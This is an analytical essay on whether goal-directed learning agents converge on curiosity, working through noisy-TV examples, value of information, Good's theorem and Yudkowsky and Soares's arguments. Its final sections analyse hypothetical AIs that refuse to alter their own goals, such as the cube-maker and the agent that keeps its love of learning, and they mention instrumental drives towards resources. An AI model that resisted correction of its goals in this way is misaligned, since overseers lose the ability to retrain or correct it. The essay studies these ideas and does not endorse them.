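# Whether bounded goal-directed learners converge on learning-progress curiosity

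## Curiosity, noise and what convergence would mean

Curiosity is the motive to find things out. Since about 1990 researchers have tried to build it into machines, mostly within reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts over time towards the actions that bring more reward. The method works badly when rewards are rare. An agent rewarded only at the exit of a maze may wander for a very long time before it receives any signal. Designers therefore often add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) defines the total reward as the external reward plus β times the intrinsic one, where the designer chooses the weight β.

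Whatever its goal, an agent will usually do better if it understands the parts of the world that are relevant to its choices, and it gains nothing by studying pure noise. Capable learners with very different goals might therefore all end up with much the same curiosity, directed at whatever they can still learn. Or they might need no curiosity as such, only the ability to work out what a piece of information is worth to them. An intermediate position is that limited learners cannot calculate that value and need some built-in substitute for it. These possibilities are hard to debate while "curiosity" and "converge" each have several meanings.

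The noisy TV is the standard problem case for rewarding an agent for observations that it failed to predict. Such a reward can work surprisingly well. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on it alone, with no access to the score, and the agents still collected more points than a random player in 70 to 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on how they encoded the screen. But if the agent's world contains a television showing static, no frame helps to predict the next, so the agent's error never falls and it keeps being rewarded for watching. The same problem arises if the agent holds the remote control because, as Burda and colleagues observe, an agent that is itself the source of the randomness can reward itself without making any progress. In the terms of *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), watching adds no value of information,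 meaning that the agent can expect to do no better at its goal for having watched.

### Error, information and progress

The agent in front of the television fails to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Reducible (epistemic) uncertainty comes from not yet knowing how the world works, and more data would shrink it. Irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty, the only kind in television static, is randomness in the outcomes themselves. As Hou and colleagues put it, this uncertainty would remain even with infinite data.

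A toy example makes the difference exact. An agent can look at any of four channels, one reading at a time.

- Channel A always shows the same symbol.
- Channel B shows flips of a coin that the agent knows to be fair.
- Channel C shows flips of a bent coin. It lands heads with probability 0.9 or with probability 0.1, the agent begins by thinking these equally likely, and it wins a prize if it correctly names which.
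- Channel D shows flips of another coin like the one in C, but there is no prize and nothing else hangs on the answer.

B is the noisy TV in miniature, and A is a blank wall.

Prediction error measures how badly the agent's model did on what it just saw. One can measure it as a distance between the predicted and the actual observation, or as surprise in bits:

$$\text{surprise}(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

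Here p(x) is the probability that the agent gave to the observation x before seeing it. On channel A the surprise is 0. On B each face had probability one half, so one look gives 1 bit of surprise. On C the chance of heads is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, which is also one half, so the first look also gives 1 bit, and the same holds for D. A reward for surprise is therefore the same for a first look at B, C or D. Over time the problem gets worse, because B keeps giving 1 bit per flip however long the agent watches, while C and D give less and less.

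Information gain looks past the observation to what the observation reveals about some unknown, such as which coin is in the machine. Write c for the unknown and H for entropy, the average surprise that a set of probabilities implies. Then the expected gain from a look is

$$\text{IG} = H(c) - \mathbb{E}_x\left[H(c \mid x)\right]$$

For channel C, the agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin. If it sees heads, the probability of the heads-heavy coin rises from 0.5 to 0.9 by Bayes' rule, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Seeing tails leaves the same amount. One look therefore gives the agent 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits of information. The gain on D is the same because the formula does not include the prize. On A and B the gain is 0 because the agent already knows everything there is to know about them. The bit of surprise on C thus consists of 0.47 bits from the coin's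 own randomness and 0.53 bits that the agent can remove by learning, whereas on B the whole bit is randomness.

Learning progress is the improvement in the agent's predictions. If e is the prediction error, m<sub>t</sub> the agent's model before an update and m<sub>t+1</sub> the model after it, then

$$\text{LP}_t = e(x \mid m_t) - e(x \mid m_{t+1})$$

with both models facing the same data, or at least data of the same sort. After one flip on channel C the agent expects the same face again with probability 0.82 (that is, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and its average surprise on the next flip drops from 1 bit to 0.68. That is progress of 0.32 bits. A second look has an information gain of only 0.21 bits, and with enough flips the surprise settles at 0.47, where there is nothing more to learn. An agent that follows learning progress would by then be bored with C.

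| Channel | Prize | Surprise of the first look | Information gain | Learning progress on the next flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: constant | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: fair coin | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: bent coin | yes | 1 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| D: bent coin | no | 1 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

(All figures are averages, in bits.)

Information gain and learning progress pick out the same channels as worth sampling, but they are different quantities and can have opposite signs. Suppose the coin in C is heads-heavy and the first flip comes up tails. The agent's uncertainty about the coin falls by 0.53 bits, but its beliefs move the wrong way, and its average surprise on later flips rises from 1 bit to about 2.26. It has gained information in the technical sense but become worse at predicting. Averaging over the possible outcomes removes the conflict in this example. Under assumptions about how the data depend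 on the model, Hou and colleagues prove more generally that an averaged measure of progress is zero exactly when information gain is zero, and never falls below a fixed multiple of that gain. They describe progress as a monotone indicator of information gain, but the theorem doesn't establish this, because it allows progress and information gain to rank two situations in opposite orders.

### Where learning progress comes from

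The idea is Jürgen Schmidhuber's. In 1990 he proposed rewarding a controller whenever its world model (the part that predicts what the environment will do next) made a mistake. He expected the controller to move on as the model learned and its errors shrank. A year later, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) explained why this fails. Where the environment is random, the errors do not shrink, so the controller stays there, as it does in the noisy TV problem.

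Schmidhuber's solution was to treat curiosity as the desire to improve the world model, and to reward improvement. A second module learns how reliable the world model's predictions are in each situation, and the controller receives the change in that estimate, positive or negative, as its reward. He tested the scheme in a simulated world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed. The world model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than it did under random exploration. This is weaker evidence for rewarding progress rather than error than it seems, because the test compared the scheme only with random exploration and didn't include an agent rewarded for raw error.

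Later versions changed what counts as improvement. Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* describes a 1995 version in which the reward was proportional to the relative entropy between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation, which is also called information gain.

*Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) sets out his broader theory of compression progress. The agent stores its whole history and keeps looking for a shorter encoding of it, and its intrinsic reward is the number of bits each improvement saves. An agent in a dark room can soon compress its history almost to nothing, while an agent in front of white noise cannot compress its history at all. Neither can save any more bits, so neither earns further reward. The agent is rewarded only when its data contains a regularity that it has not found yet.

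The obvious way to measure progress, comparing an agent's recent errors with slightly earlier ones, can show progress when the agent has learned nothing. This problem accounts for much of the later work. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, rightly call the method nonsense. When a robot stops trying to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind and turns to a white wall, its errors drop sharply without any learning. In the toy example, an agent could earn 1 bit of fake progress whenever it switched from B to A. Schmidhuber avoided this by testing the old and new models on the same data.

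Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, worried that a comparison across a single update would depend too much on chance. Their robot instead splits its experience into regions of similar situations, keeps a running list of errors for each region, and measures its progress there by how far the smoothed average error has fallen. It then chooses the action it expects to produce the largest fall. On a baby's play mat with objects to manipulate, the robot first spent its time on what was easy to learn, then moved on to harder things, and avoided situations in which it could learn nothing.

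*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) puts these rewards on a single scale by subtracting a baseline from the current prediction error. A baseline of zero gives the error reward of 1990. A baseline equal to the error that remains after one update gives a one-step form of the 1991 reward. Bhaskara and Wang recommend using the error that would remain once the model had finished learning. On channel C, that reward would be 1 − 0.47 bits, which is again the information gain. It measures how much the agent has left to learn, while the 1991 reward measures how much it has just learned.

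### What "converge" could mean

Someone who predicts that capable agents will converge on curiosity may have any of three claims in mind, and they need quite different support.

The weakest claim is that agents will behave as if they were seeking learnable things, spending time on channel C and ignoring A and B. This leaves open what goes on inside them. An agent that cares only about the prize and calculates correctly would also look at C, but it would ignore D, which an agent that follows learning progress has no reason to do. So even the behavioural claim is ambiguous until its defender specifies whether "learnable things" means all of them or only those that matter to the agent's goal.

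A stronger claim, about mechanism, is that agents will come to compute some quantity that tracks learning progress, and that this quantity will steer where they look. It would be high where their predictions are improving and near zero for A and B. The quantity could still be only a tool, which an agent might use as a rough guide to what will be useful later.

The strongest claim is that agents will value learning for its own sake, not only for what it brings. People easily confuse this claim about motive with the claim about mechanism, because the engineering literature calls any reward that the agent computes for itself "intrinsic". Oudeyer and Kaplan warn against this confusion. A child who works hard at her homework because she wants a certain job as an adult has an internal motive, since nobody is pushing her, but she is still learning as a means to something else. If she works because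 she enjoys the mathematics, her motivation is intrinsic. Their own definition goes further and calls motivation intrinsic when the interest of a situation depends on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what the information means. On that definition C and D must be equally interesting, because the prize is part of what C means to the agent and the definition ignores meaning.

Channel D is therefore the one to watch. Suppose each look uses a little of the agent's resources, and the agent is sure that nothing will ever depend on D's coin. If it looks anyway, calculation of the prize cannot explain why. That would not establish the claim about motive, since an agent following a crude rule of thumb would look too. A better test is whether the agent stops looking at D once it notices the waste and can change its own habits. It has a reason to stop if learning was only a means, but no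 such reason if it values learning itself.

The question also specifies that the learners are goal-directed and bounded. A goal-directed agent chooses actions for what they contribute to some end, so learning is at first a means to that end. This limits what one can infer from the agents of Burda and colleagues, or from the robot on the play mat. Their designers installed the curiosity, so these experiments show how agents behave when given a curiosity reward, but they are not evidence that an agent with another goal would acquire one. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes intrinsically motivated methods, which choose exploratory actions without regard to the task's reward, from deliberate exploration, which comes out of solving the trade-off between learning and collecting reward. Deliberate exploration includes meta-learning,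 in which training on many tasks teaches the agent to adapt quickly to a new one. Curiosity in agents of the deliberate kind would be much more direct evidence about convergence.

A bounded agent has too little data, memory, computation or planning depth to calculate the best course of action exactly. For such an agent, what counts as noise depends partly on its own limits. Oudeyer and colleagues give the example of a robot that runs fast against a wall. The laws of mechanics determine the bounce, but the robot would need perfect knowledge of its own body and the wall to predict it, so the bounce is effectively random to the robot. Bhaskara and Wang likewise note that, for a model of finite size, their baseline includes the errors that the model could never remove. If a good pseudo-random generator produced the flips on channel B, an unlimited agent might work out the generator and predict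 every flip, but a bounded agent would be right to turn its attention to something else.

Limits also change what we should expect agents to converge on. *Driven by Compression Progress* grants that universal learning methods, which are optimal in theory but ignore practical running time, would discover curiosity to the extent that it helps. For agents with a fixed budget of operations per second and rare rewards, it recommends that designers build in a curiosity drive so that the agent doesn't have to spend resources discovering it. If somebody has to build the drive in, then bounded learners do not converge on it by themselves, unless training or evolution instils it.

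## The case that almost any goal makes learnable things worth learning

An agent that wants only the prize on channel C has a reason to look at C even if it has no curiosity. If nearly every goal gives an agent the same kind of reason to look at a great many things, then an agent with almost any goal will have an interest in what it can learn.

### What a look is worth

The value of information is the expected payoff of the agent's best choice after looking, minus the expected payoff of its best choice now. Write w for whatever the payoff depends on, a for an act, u(a, w) for the payoff of that act, and x for the observation. Then

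$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,w)\mid x]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,w)]$$

Suppose correctly naming the coin on channel C earns a reward of 1. An agent that guesses without looking is right half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5. After seeing one flip, it can name the coin that the flip favours and be right with probability 0.9. Seeing the flip therefore adds 0.4 to its expected reward, and the agent should look if doing so uses up less than that. Seeing a flip on channel D has the same information gain but is worth nothing, because no reward depends on D's coin.

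Observing irrelevant noise has zero value. Suppose the observation x is independent of w. Then the agent's probabilities for w stay the same whatever x turns out to be. Every act keeps its expected payoff, so the best act is still best and the two terms in the formula cancel. If looking uses up anything of value, even a moment the agent could have used for something else, it is a net loss.

The proof relies on the goal being independent of what the agent observes, not on the observations being random. Television static is worthless because hardly any goal depends on it. But if the agent could bet on one particular flip of the fair coin on channel B, seeing the result first would raise its probability of winning from 0.5 to 1, even though it has nothing left to learn about the coin.

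### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that making a free observation before choosing never lowers an ideally rational agent's expected payoff, even though evidence can mislead. The observation raises the expected payoff if some possible result would lead the agent to a better choice. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits L. J. Savage with a proof from 1954 and extends the result to agents whose evidence is itself uncertain. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

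The proof compares two sums. If P(w, x) is the agent's probability for w and x together, the theorem is that

$$\sum_x \max_a \sum_w P(w,x)\,u(a,w) \;\geq\; \max_a \sum_x \sum_w P(w,x)\,u(a,w)$$

On the left, the agent observes first and then picks the best act for each observation, while on the right it must choose one act before observing. The agent on the left could still pick that same act whatever it observed, so it cannot expect to do worse. On channel C, the probability that the coin is heads-heavy and lands heads is 0.45, and the probability that it is heads-heavy and lands tails is 0.05. These are reversed for the tails-heavy coin. An agent that always names the heads-heavy coin wins with probability 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. If it names the heads-heavy coin after heads and the tails-heavy coin after tails, it wins with probability 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9.

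The proof is valid, but it relies on conditions that Ahmed and Salow set out in *Don't Look Now*. The agent must maximise expected utility and update by conditionalization, which means that its new probabilities are its old ones conditional on what it learned. It must give up nothing to make the observation, including time and other opportunities. Making the observation must also not affect anything that the payoff depends on. A cook who opens the oven to check on a soufflé violates this condition, because opening the door can make the soufflé collapse.

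A less obvious problem is that an agent may not know exactly what it has learned. Ahmed and Salow adapt an example by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which an unmarked clock has one hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A viewer can judge the hand's position only to within one place. If it points at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those are even. If it points at 52, two of the three possible positions are odd. Either way, once she has looked, the wrong answer to "odd or even?" is about 67 per cent likely given what she has learned.

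Now she can buy two bets at 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if the position is odd and one that pays a dollar if it is even. Before looking, she would refuse both because each is worth only 50 cents to her. After looking, she would buy the one that loses. If she knows all this in advance, she should refuse to look even for free.

Good's inequality fails here because it requires the possible observations to be mutually exclusive, while her possible pieces of evidence overlap. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's general conclusion "clearly false". Ahmed and Salow think a weaker principle survives: it is rational to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and looking first is good advice when it lets you do so.

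For bounded learners, ordinary failures of Good's theorem probably matter more than the clock example. Ahmed and Salow cite 1989 work by Geanakoplos, who traced these failures to forgetfulness, wishful thinking and taking signals at face value. A learner with little memory and a rough model of its sensors may well have such defects. It will usually still gain by looking before it acts, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

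### Planning to learn

Good's agent looks once and then acts, but most agents keep making choices, so a look can also be valuable for what it lets the agent do next. Suppose the first flip on channel C came up heads. A second heads would confirm the agent's opinion, and tails would bring it back to even odds, where it could still do no better than name the heads-heavy coin. Since the agent would name the same coin in both cases, a second look is worth exactly 0 if it is the last. But if the agent may look a third time whenever the first two flips disagree, its chance of winning rises from 0.9 to 0.972. If a win scores 1, the agent should continue as long as each look subtracts less than about 0.06 from its score, whereas an agent that valued looks one at a time would stop after the first flip.

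The standard treatment of this problem is the Bayes-adaptive decision problem, which dates from around 1959. *BAMDP Shaping*, by Aly Lidayan, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, uses it to analyse how a rational learner should explore. The Bayes-adaptive problem treats what the agent knows as part of its state. In an ordinary decision problem, the state is physical, such as the agent's position in a maze. The Bayes-adaptive version pairs this physical state s with the history h of everything the agent has observed so far. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the worlds it might be in, and updates these probabilities with each observation. An action therefore changes both the agent's physical state and its beliefs.

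If the state includes what the agent knows, the agent doesn't need a separate reward for learning. An agent that plans to get the most expected total reward in this enlarged problem will do exactly the amount of exploring that maximises that reward, because its plans take into account what it will have learned by the time it chooses again.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell illustrate this with a caterpillar. It hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. There is a bush nearby, and moving between the two plants costs 5. With probability 0.1 the bush offers food worth 150 per step, and otherwise it offers nothing. The caterpillar discounts the future by a factor γ per step, so that a reward one step away counts γ times as much as the same reward now. Let γ be 0.95. Eating on the weed forever is then worth

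$$\frac{21}{1-0.95} = 420$$

What is a trip to the bush worth? If the caterpillar finds food there, it stays, and that is worth 150/(1 − 0.95) = 3,000. If it finds none, it has wasted a bite, pays 5 to go back, and eats on the weed forever, which from the moment of the wasted bite is worth about 374. The first bite at the bush is therefore worth

$$0.1 \times 3000 + 0.9 \times 374 \approx 637$$

The caterpillar loses 5 and takes one step to get there, so the plan is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637, or about 600. It should go, even though it will find nothing nine times out of ten.

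The advantage comes entirely from being able to change plans. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell compare this with a learner that considers only fixed plans and ignores that it would revise them. Eating on the weed forever is worth 420 to that learner too, but going to the bush and staying there whatever it finds is worth only 280, and moving back and forth forever is worth −100. So it stays on the weed and never finds out what the bush is like, even though it has the right probabilities. Many common learning algorithms resemble this learner, and *BAMDP Shaping* gives that as a reason designers add rewards for exploration.

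If the caterpillar is impatient, with γ = 0.8, staying is worth 105 and the trip is worth about 101, so it should stay. The bush is as promising as before, but the caterpillar values its benefits less because they come later. The trip becomes the better choice only when γ is above roughly 0.815. Even the patient caterpillar should stay if the chance of food is below about 3 per cent. A perfectly rational agent can therefore spend its whole life on a weed next to a bush full of food. Having a goal gives an agent a reason to look only if it is patient enough and the stakes and the odds are high enough.

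*BAMDP Shaping* also splits the value of being in a state into two parts:

$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{opportunity}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,h) - V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{information}}$$

Here V* is the expected return of an optimal learner, and h<sub>0</sub> is the initial history, before the learner has learned anything. The value of opportunity is what the physical state would be worth to a learner that still had only its initial beliefs, so it is high close to a goal whose location the learner knows. The value of information is what the learner's knowledge adds to that value. Exploring an empty part of a maze increases the value of information, because the learner then has a smaller area to search.

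This value of information differs slightly from the one defined earlier, in that it applies to information the learner already has and can be negative. The position of a caterpillar at the bush that has not yet tasted anything is worth 637. If the caterpillar learns that the bush is empty, its position is worth 394, so the information is worth −243, although the caterpillar is better off knowing. If it learns that there is food, the information is worth about +2,363. The average over both cases is about +18. A free glance at the bush before the first bite would be worth that much, because it might save the caterpillar a wasted bite. Good's theorem concerns averages of this kind, taken before the agent looks.

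### From one goal to almost any goal

The usual way to generalise from one goal to many is the argument from instrumental convergence, associated mainly with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It holds that some means serve so many ends that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue them. The AI safety advocate Connor Leahy gave a short version on the Clearer Thinking podcast, arguing that whatever your goal is, it is useful to have resources, to be more intelligent and to "learn things about your environment".

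If an observation would change an agent's probabilities at all, it is worth having for some bet, namely one that the agent would accept after one result and refuse after another. So anything an agent can learn is useful for some possible goal. The claim that it is useful for *almost any* goal is much stronger. An agent with a prize on C has no use for D, and vice versa, so the two agree only in ignoring A and B.

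The argument works best for facts that bear on many goals, such as what the agent's own actions do, where it can get energy, or how other agents will respond to it. We should expect agents with different goals to converge on learning these facts, but this would not lead them to learn everything they could.

Defenders of the view can reply that an agent seldom knows which goals it will have later. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will attach a prize of 1 to D's coin when it is too late to look. Looking at D now is then worth 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and the agent should look if doing so costs less than that. In Schmidhuber's description, a baby that is neither hungry nor thirsty still experiments with its eyes, fingers and tongue, and what it learns about the effects of its actions will help it later, when it needs to get to food or away from heat.

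*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the same point well, though it was written to reject the conclusion. Knowledge sometimes turns out to be valuable in ways nobody could have foreseen, and a mind with no interest in learning might even die because of a fact it never tried to learn.

I think the best version of the case is that the more varied and uncertain an agent's future tasks are, the less C and D differ, while static remains useless for almost all of those tasks.

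Even in this version, "almost" has no precise meaning. The share of possible goals that make a given fact worth learning depends on how the goals are weighted, and the argument from instrumental convergence does not settle the weighting. Some goals are clear exceptions. An agent that has already achieved everything it wants, or gets the same reward whatever it does, has no use for information. The argument also does not establish how much an agent should give up for information. If D had only a one in a thousand chance of carrying a prize, a look would be worth 0.0004, and almost any other use of the agent's time would be better.

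### What capable agents must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about what an agent must already know if it can achieve many goals. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. The agent can handle goals of up to n sub-goals in a row, meaning that it succeeds at each such goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

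Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can see how such an agent responds to different goals can reconstruct a predictive model of the environment. If p is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and p̂ is the reconstructed one, then

$$|\hat{p} - p| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.11 when n is 50 and about 0.01 when n is 5,000. An agent that can reliably carry out longer plans must have more accurate information about the environment in its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions.

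The proof has the agent choose between two goals, of which it can achieve only one. Suppose we want to know how likely a lever is to open a door. We could let the agent choose between the goal that the door opens at most k times in n pulls and the goal that it opens more than k times. A competent agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve. We can vary k and use the point where its choice changes to estimate the probability, as reflected in its policy, of the door opening on each pull.

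This result is much more definite than the argument from instrumental convergence, but it assumes the breadth that the earlier argument was meant to establish. The theorem applies to agents that are good at many goals, so it doesn't cover an agent with one fixed goal, such as getting to the exit of a maze. Richens and colleagues note that recovering the whole model requires the agent's policy for multiple goals.

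They also prove that the result fails for short-sighted agents. If an agent cares only about the state that immediately follows its first action, its policy can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities. This fits the example of the impatient caterpillar, for which learning was not worth the delay. Even far-sighted agents may lack accurate estimates of very rare events, because the bound allows an error that is large relative to a small probability.

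If the environment includes a television that shows random pictures, and some of the agent's goals depend on what it shows, the theorem implies that the agent's policy must reflect how likely each picture is. The theorem doesn't require the agent to keep watching once it has good estimates.

The main gap in the argument is that an agent can have a model without seeking information. The theorem applies however the agent was trained, so the agent may have explored, copied somebody else or learned from data that others had collected. In experiments by Richens and colleagues, an agent learned how its world worked without ever choosing what to observe. They trained it on records of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With longer records, the agent could handle longer sequences of sub-goals, and the model they recovered from its policy became more accurate,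 even though the agent still failed completely at some goals.

Richens and colleagues also say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent can only partly observe and to less general agents, but how an agent acquired its knowledge is still an open question.

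To get from the theorem to information-seeking, we also need to assume that nobody gives the agent enough data. Richens and colleagues come close to this assumption when they remark that some learning during the task will be necessary in domains where one cannot feasibly learn an adequate model. An agent in that position has a reason to seek out the information it lacks, and the Bayes-adaptive problem describes how it would do so if it could calculate perfectly. I think these points together make a persuasive case that capable agents in unfamiliar environments will often behave as if they were curious about things that matter to their goals.

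### Curious for its own sake?

Some people go further and predict what such machines will care about, whereas the arguments above concern what would be useful to them. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), Schmidhuber was asked whether machines smarter than humans might one day rule us. He said they would not. "As long as they don't understand life and civilisation," he predicted, they would be "super interested in us and their origins". He called this artificial curiosity, the term for his own line of research. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* reports a more general claim that its authors have often heard, that AIs would inevitably value novelty and the creative spirit because nothing intelligent could refuse to explore and learn.

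But the usefulness of learning doesn't show that an agent would be curious, since it can look at C only for the prize. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* objects that the argument supports only the claim that an AI must somehow do what curiosity causes humans to do. Schmidhuber may still be right about agents that he designs to be curious, but any other agent would need some other reason to be interested in us.

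Elon Musk's remark that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023) is also about design. He was explaining why he thought a "maximally curious" AI would probably be the safest kind to build. He wasn't claiming that every capable AI would become curious.

Even if he built one, it might not stay interested in us. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode, Schmidhuber expected AIs to be fascinated by life at first and to lose interest once they understood it. Other AIs would then be a more interesting source of information for them. An agent that follows learning progress would treat us the same way it treats channel C.

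## The case that calculation makes a separate curiosity drive unnecessary

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the supplement to their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that an agent with almost any goal has reason to find things out, but they deny that this would make it curious. They wrote it for people who hope that a superintelligent AI would come to share human feelings and therefore treat us well. Curiosity is their first example, and they think the same reasoning applies to boredom, humour and friendship.

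The argument has four steps:

1. To predict and steer the world, an agent must investigate things that it does not understand.
2. It can do this by estimating what information is worth to its goals, even when the information has no obvious use. It need not enjoy discovery or value it for its own sake.
3. An agent that already makes such estimates has no reason to give itself a curiosity drive.
4. An agent that starts out with a curiosity drive may well replace it with these estimates, because they do the same work more efficiently.

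Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence will most likely treat information purely as a means. They take human curiosity to include several attitudes as well as an impulse to investigate. People enjoy following the impulse, approve of that enjoyment, and value knowledge for its own sake. They may even feel kinship with a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container in the trash. An agent could have the impulse without any of these attitudes.

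### Investigating without being curious

An agent can investigate for the sake of its other goals without delighting in discovery, as it does when it looks at channel C only for the prize. People who infer curiosity from the usefulness of learning often overlook this option and assume that a mind must either delight in discovery or never investigate anything. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that if these were the only options, a superintelligence that lacked curiosity would surely add it.

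The difficult case is information with no foreseeable use. Suppose you notice an odd-looking patch of dirt. You have no reason to think it matters, but you are curious, so you dig and find buried treasure. It seems that an agent that only calculated would have walked past.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we can think up such cases only because we already have a sense of which oddities are worth investigating. A strange squawking noise in the bathroom makes a person very curious, a discoloured patch of ground makes her a little curious, and waking up with her hand still attached to her wrist doesn't make her curious at all. Evolution shaped these reactions according to what used to be useful. A different kind of mind could study past cases in which curiosity proved useful and work out how often each sort of oddity leads to something valuable. It might then investigate every squawk, but dig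 up discoloured patches only when digging takes little effort.

Suppose one odd patch in 500 hides something worth 100. Digging is then worth 0.2 on average, and the agent should dig whenever what it gives up to dig is worth less than that, even if it has no idea what it might find. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in a footnote that a mind with the general concept of the value of information can estimate the chance that a certain kind of information will be useful, without having to list particular answers and their benefits.

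This is a good answer to the claim that calculation cannot allow for surprises, but the agent still has to get its estimates from somewhere. Somebody must have dug up a lot of patches to know that one in 500 is worth the trouble. Human records would help, although people are more likely to record a treasure than an empty hole. Without records, the agent could dig up a few patches just to learn what patches are like. An ideal Bayes-adaptive planner would include the benefit of learning this in its plans, but a bounded learner may find that benefit too hard to estimate.

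Human curiosity isn't very good at picking out useful information. For a long time people were satisfied with the explanation that Thor threw lightning bolts when he was angry, while students today are often bored by the mathematics of lightning, which has far more practical value. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could adjust to changes in which knowledge is useful much faster than evolution can. The example shows that human curiosity could be improved on, but not how much of that improvement an agent with limited computation could achieve.

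Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that an agent doesn't need boredom to avoid getting stuck in a rut and missing better options. They imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to use. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind of cheesecake, never the same one twice. Once it no longer expected to find anything noticeably better, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time.

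For the first million years, this agent would behave much like one that gets bored, even if it feels no boredom, because any efficient search of a mostly unexplored space avoids covering the same ground twice. This supports the claim that capable agents converge in behaviour. The similarity ends when further search is no longer worthwhile. At that point a person would want something new, and an agent that follows learning progress would look for something else to learn, such as which coin is on channel D, but the cheesecake eater would do neither.

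### Why an agent would not add the drive

The prospect of enjoying curiosity would not persuade an AI to adopt it if doing so conflicted with the AI's existing goals. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It can correctly predict that if it changed itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and would never want to change back. But it declines, because it judges its options by the number of cubes and predicts that the change would lead to fewer of them. A person would likewise refuse a pill that made her obsessed with making cubes, even though she would be glad of it afterwards.

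Their analogy for curiosity is a drug that makes you feel delighted whenever you open a car door. You open car doors because you want to get somewhere. The drug would not make you better at buying groceries, and it might make you worse if you became addicted to opening and closing the door without getting in. Similarly, a chess player will probably do better if she protects her pawns when this helps her win than if she is emotionally attached to them.

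The analogy is persuasive for an agent that already estimates the value of information well. But car doors are a favourable example, because it is obvious when opening one is useful. The benefit of digging up a patch of dirt is remote and uncertain. Somebody who enjoys digging might well find more treasure than somebody who calculates badly when to dig. So step 3 depends on how well the agent can carry out step 2.

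### Would an agent give up a curiosity drive it already had?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect many AIs to replace a crude curiosity drive with a better calculation, because an AI's resources are finite and any that it uses on a useless puzzle aren't available for its other goals.

However, the cube-maker would not add a love of happiness because it judges the change by what it wants now, and an agent that loves learning has the same reason to keep that love. Suppose an agent will meet a series of coins like the one on channel D and can look once at each. Nothing else depends on these coins. Each look uses resources worth 0.05 and gives the agent 0.53 bits of information.

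If the agent looks only out of habit, it should stop. But if it values each bit at 0.2 for its own sake, a look is worth 0.53 × 0.2 − 0.05, or about 0.056. However intelligent it is, the agent should then refuse to remove its love of learning, because it would ignore the coins from then on and, by its present standards, lose about 0.056 each time.

Other goals can still outweigh the drive. This agent should accept a single prize worth 1 for giving up its love of learning if it expects to meet 17 such coins or fewer, and refuse if it expects more. So an agent should replace the drive only if it held the drive as a means, or if the gain to its other goals is worth more to it than the learning it gives up.

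Yudkowsky and Soares accept a condition of this kind elsewhere in the supplement. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, they call curiosity a proxy for calculating the value of information and predict that an AI is liable to replace it *if* the AI doesn't value the impulse for its own sake. They also argue that, in general, an AI will approve of the goals it already has. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall will approve of that goal because having it leads to very tall cheesecakes. An AI that loves learning could reason in the same way. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they say only that an AI with something like human curiosity might decide on reflection that it would rather not have it, and that an AI will fix its flaws by its own idea of what a flaw is.

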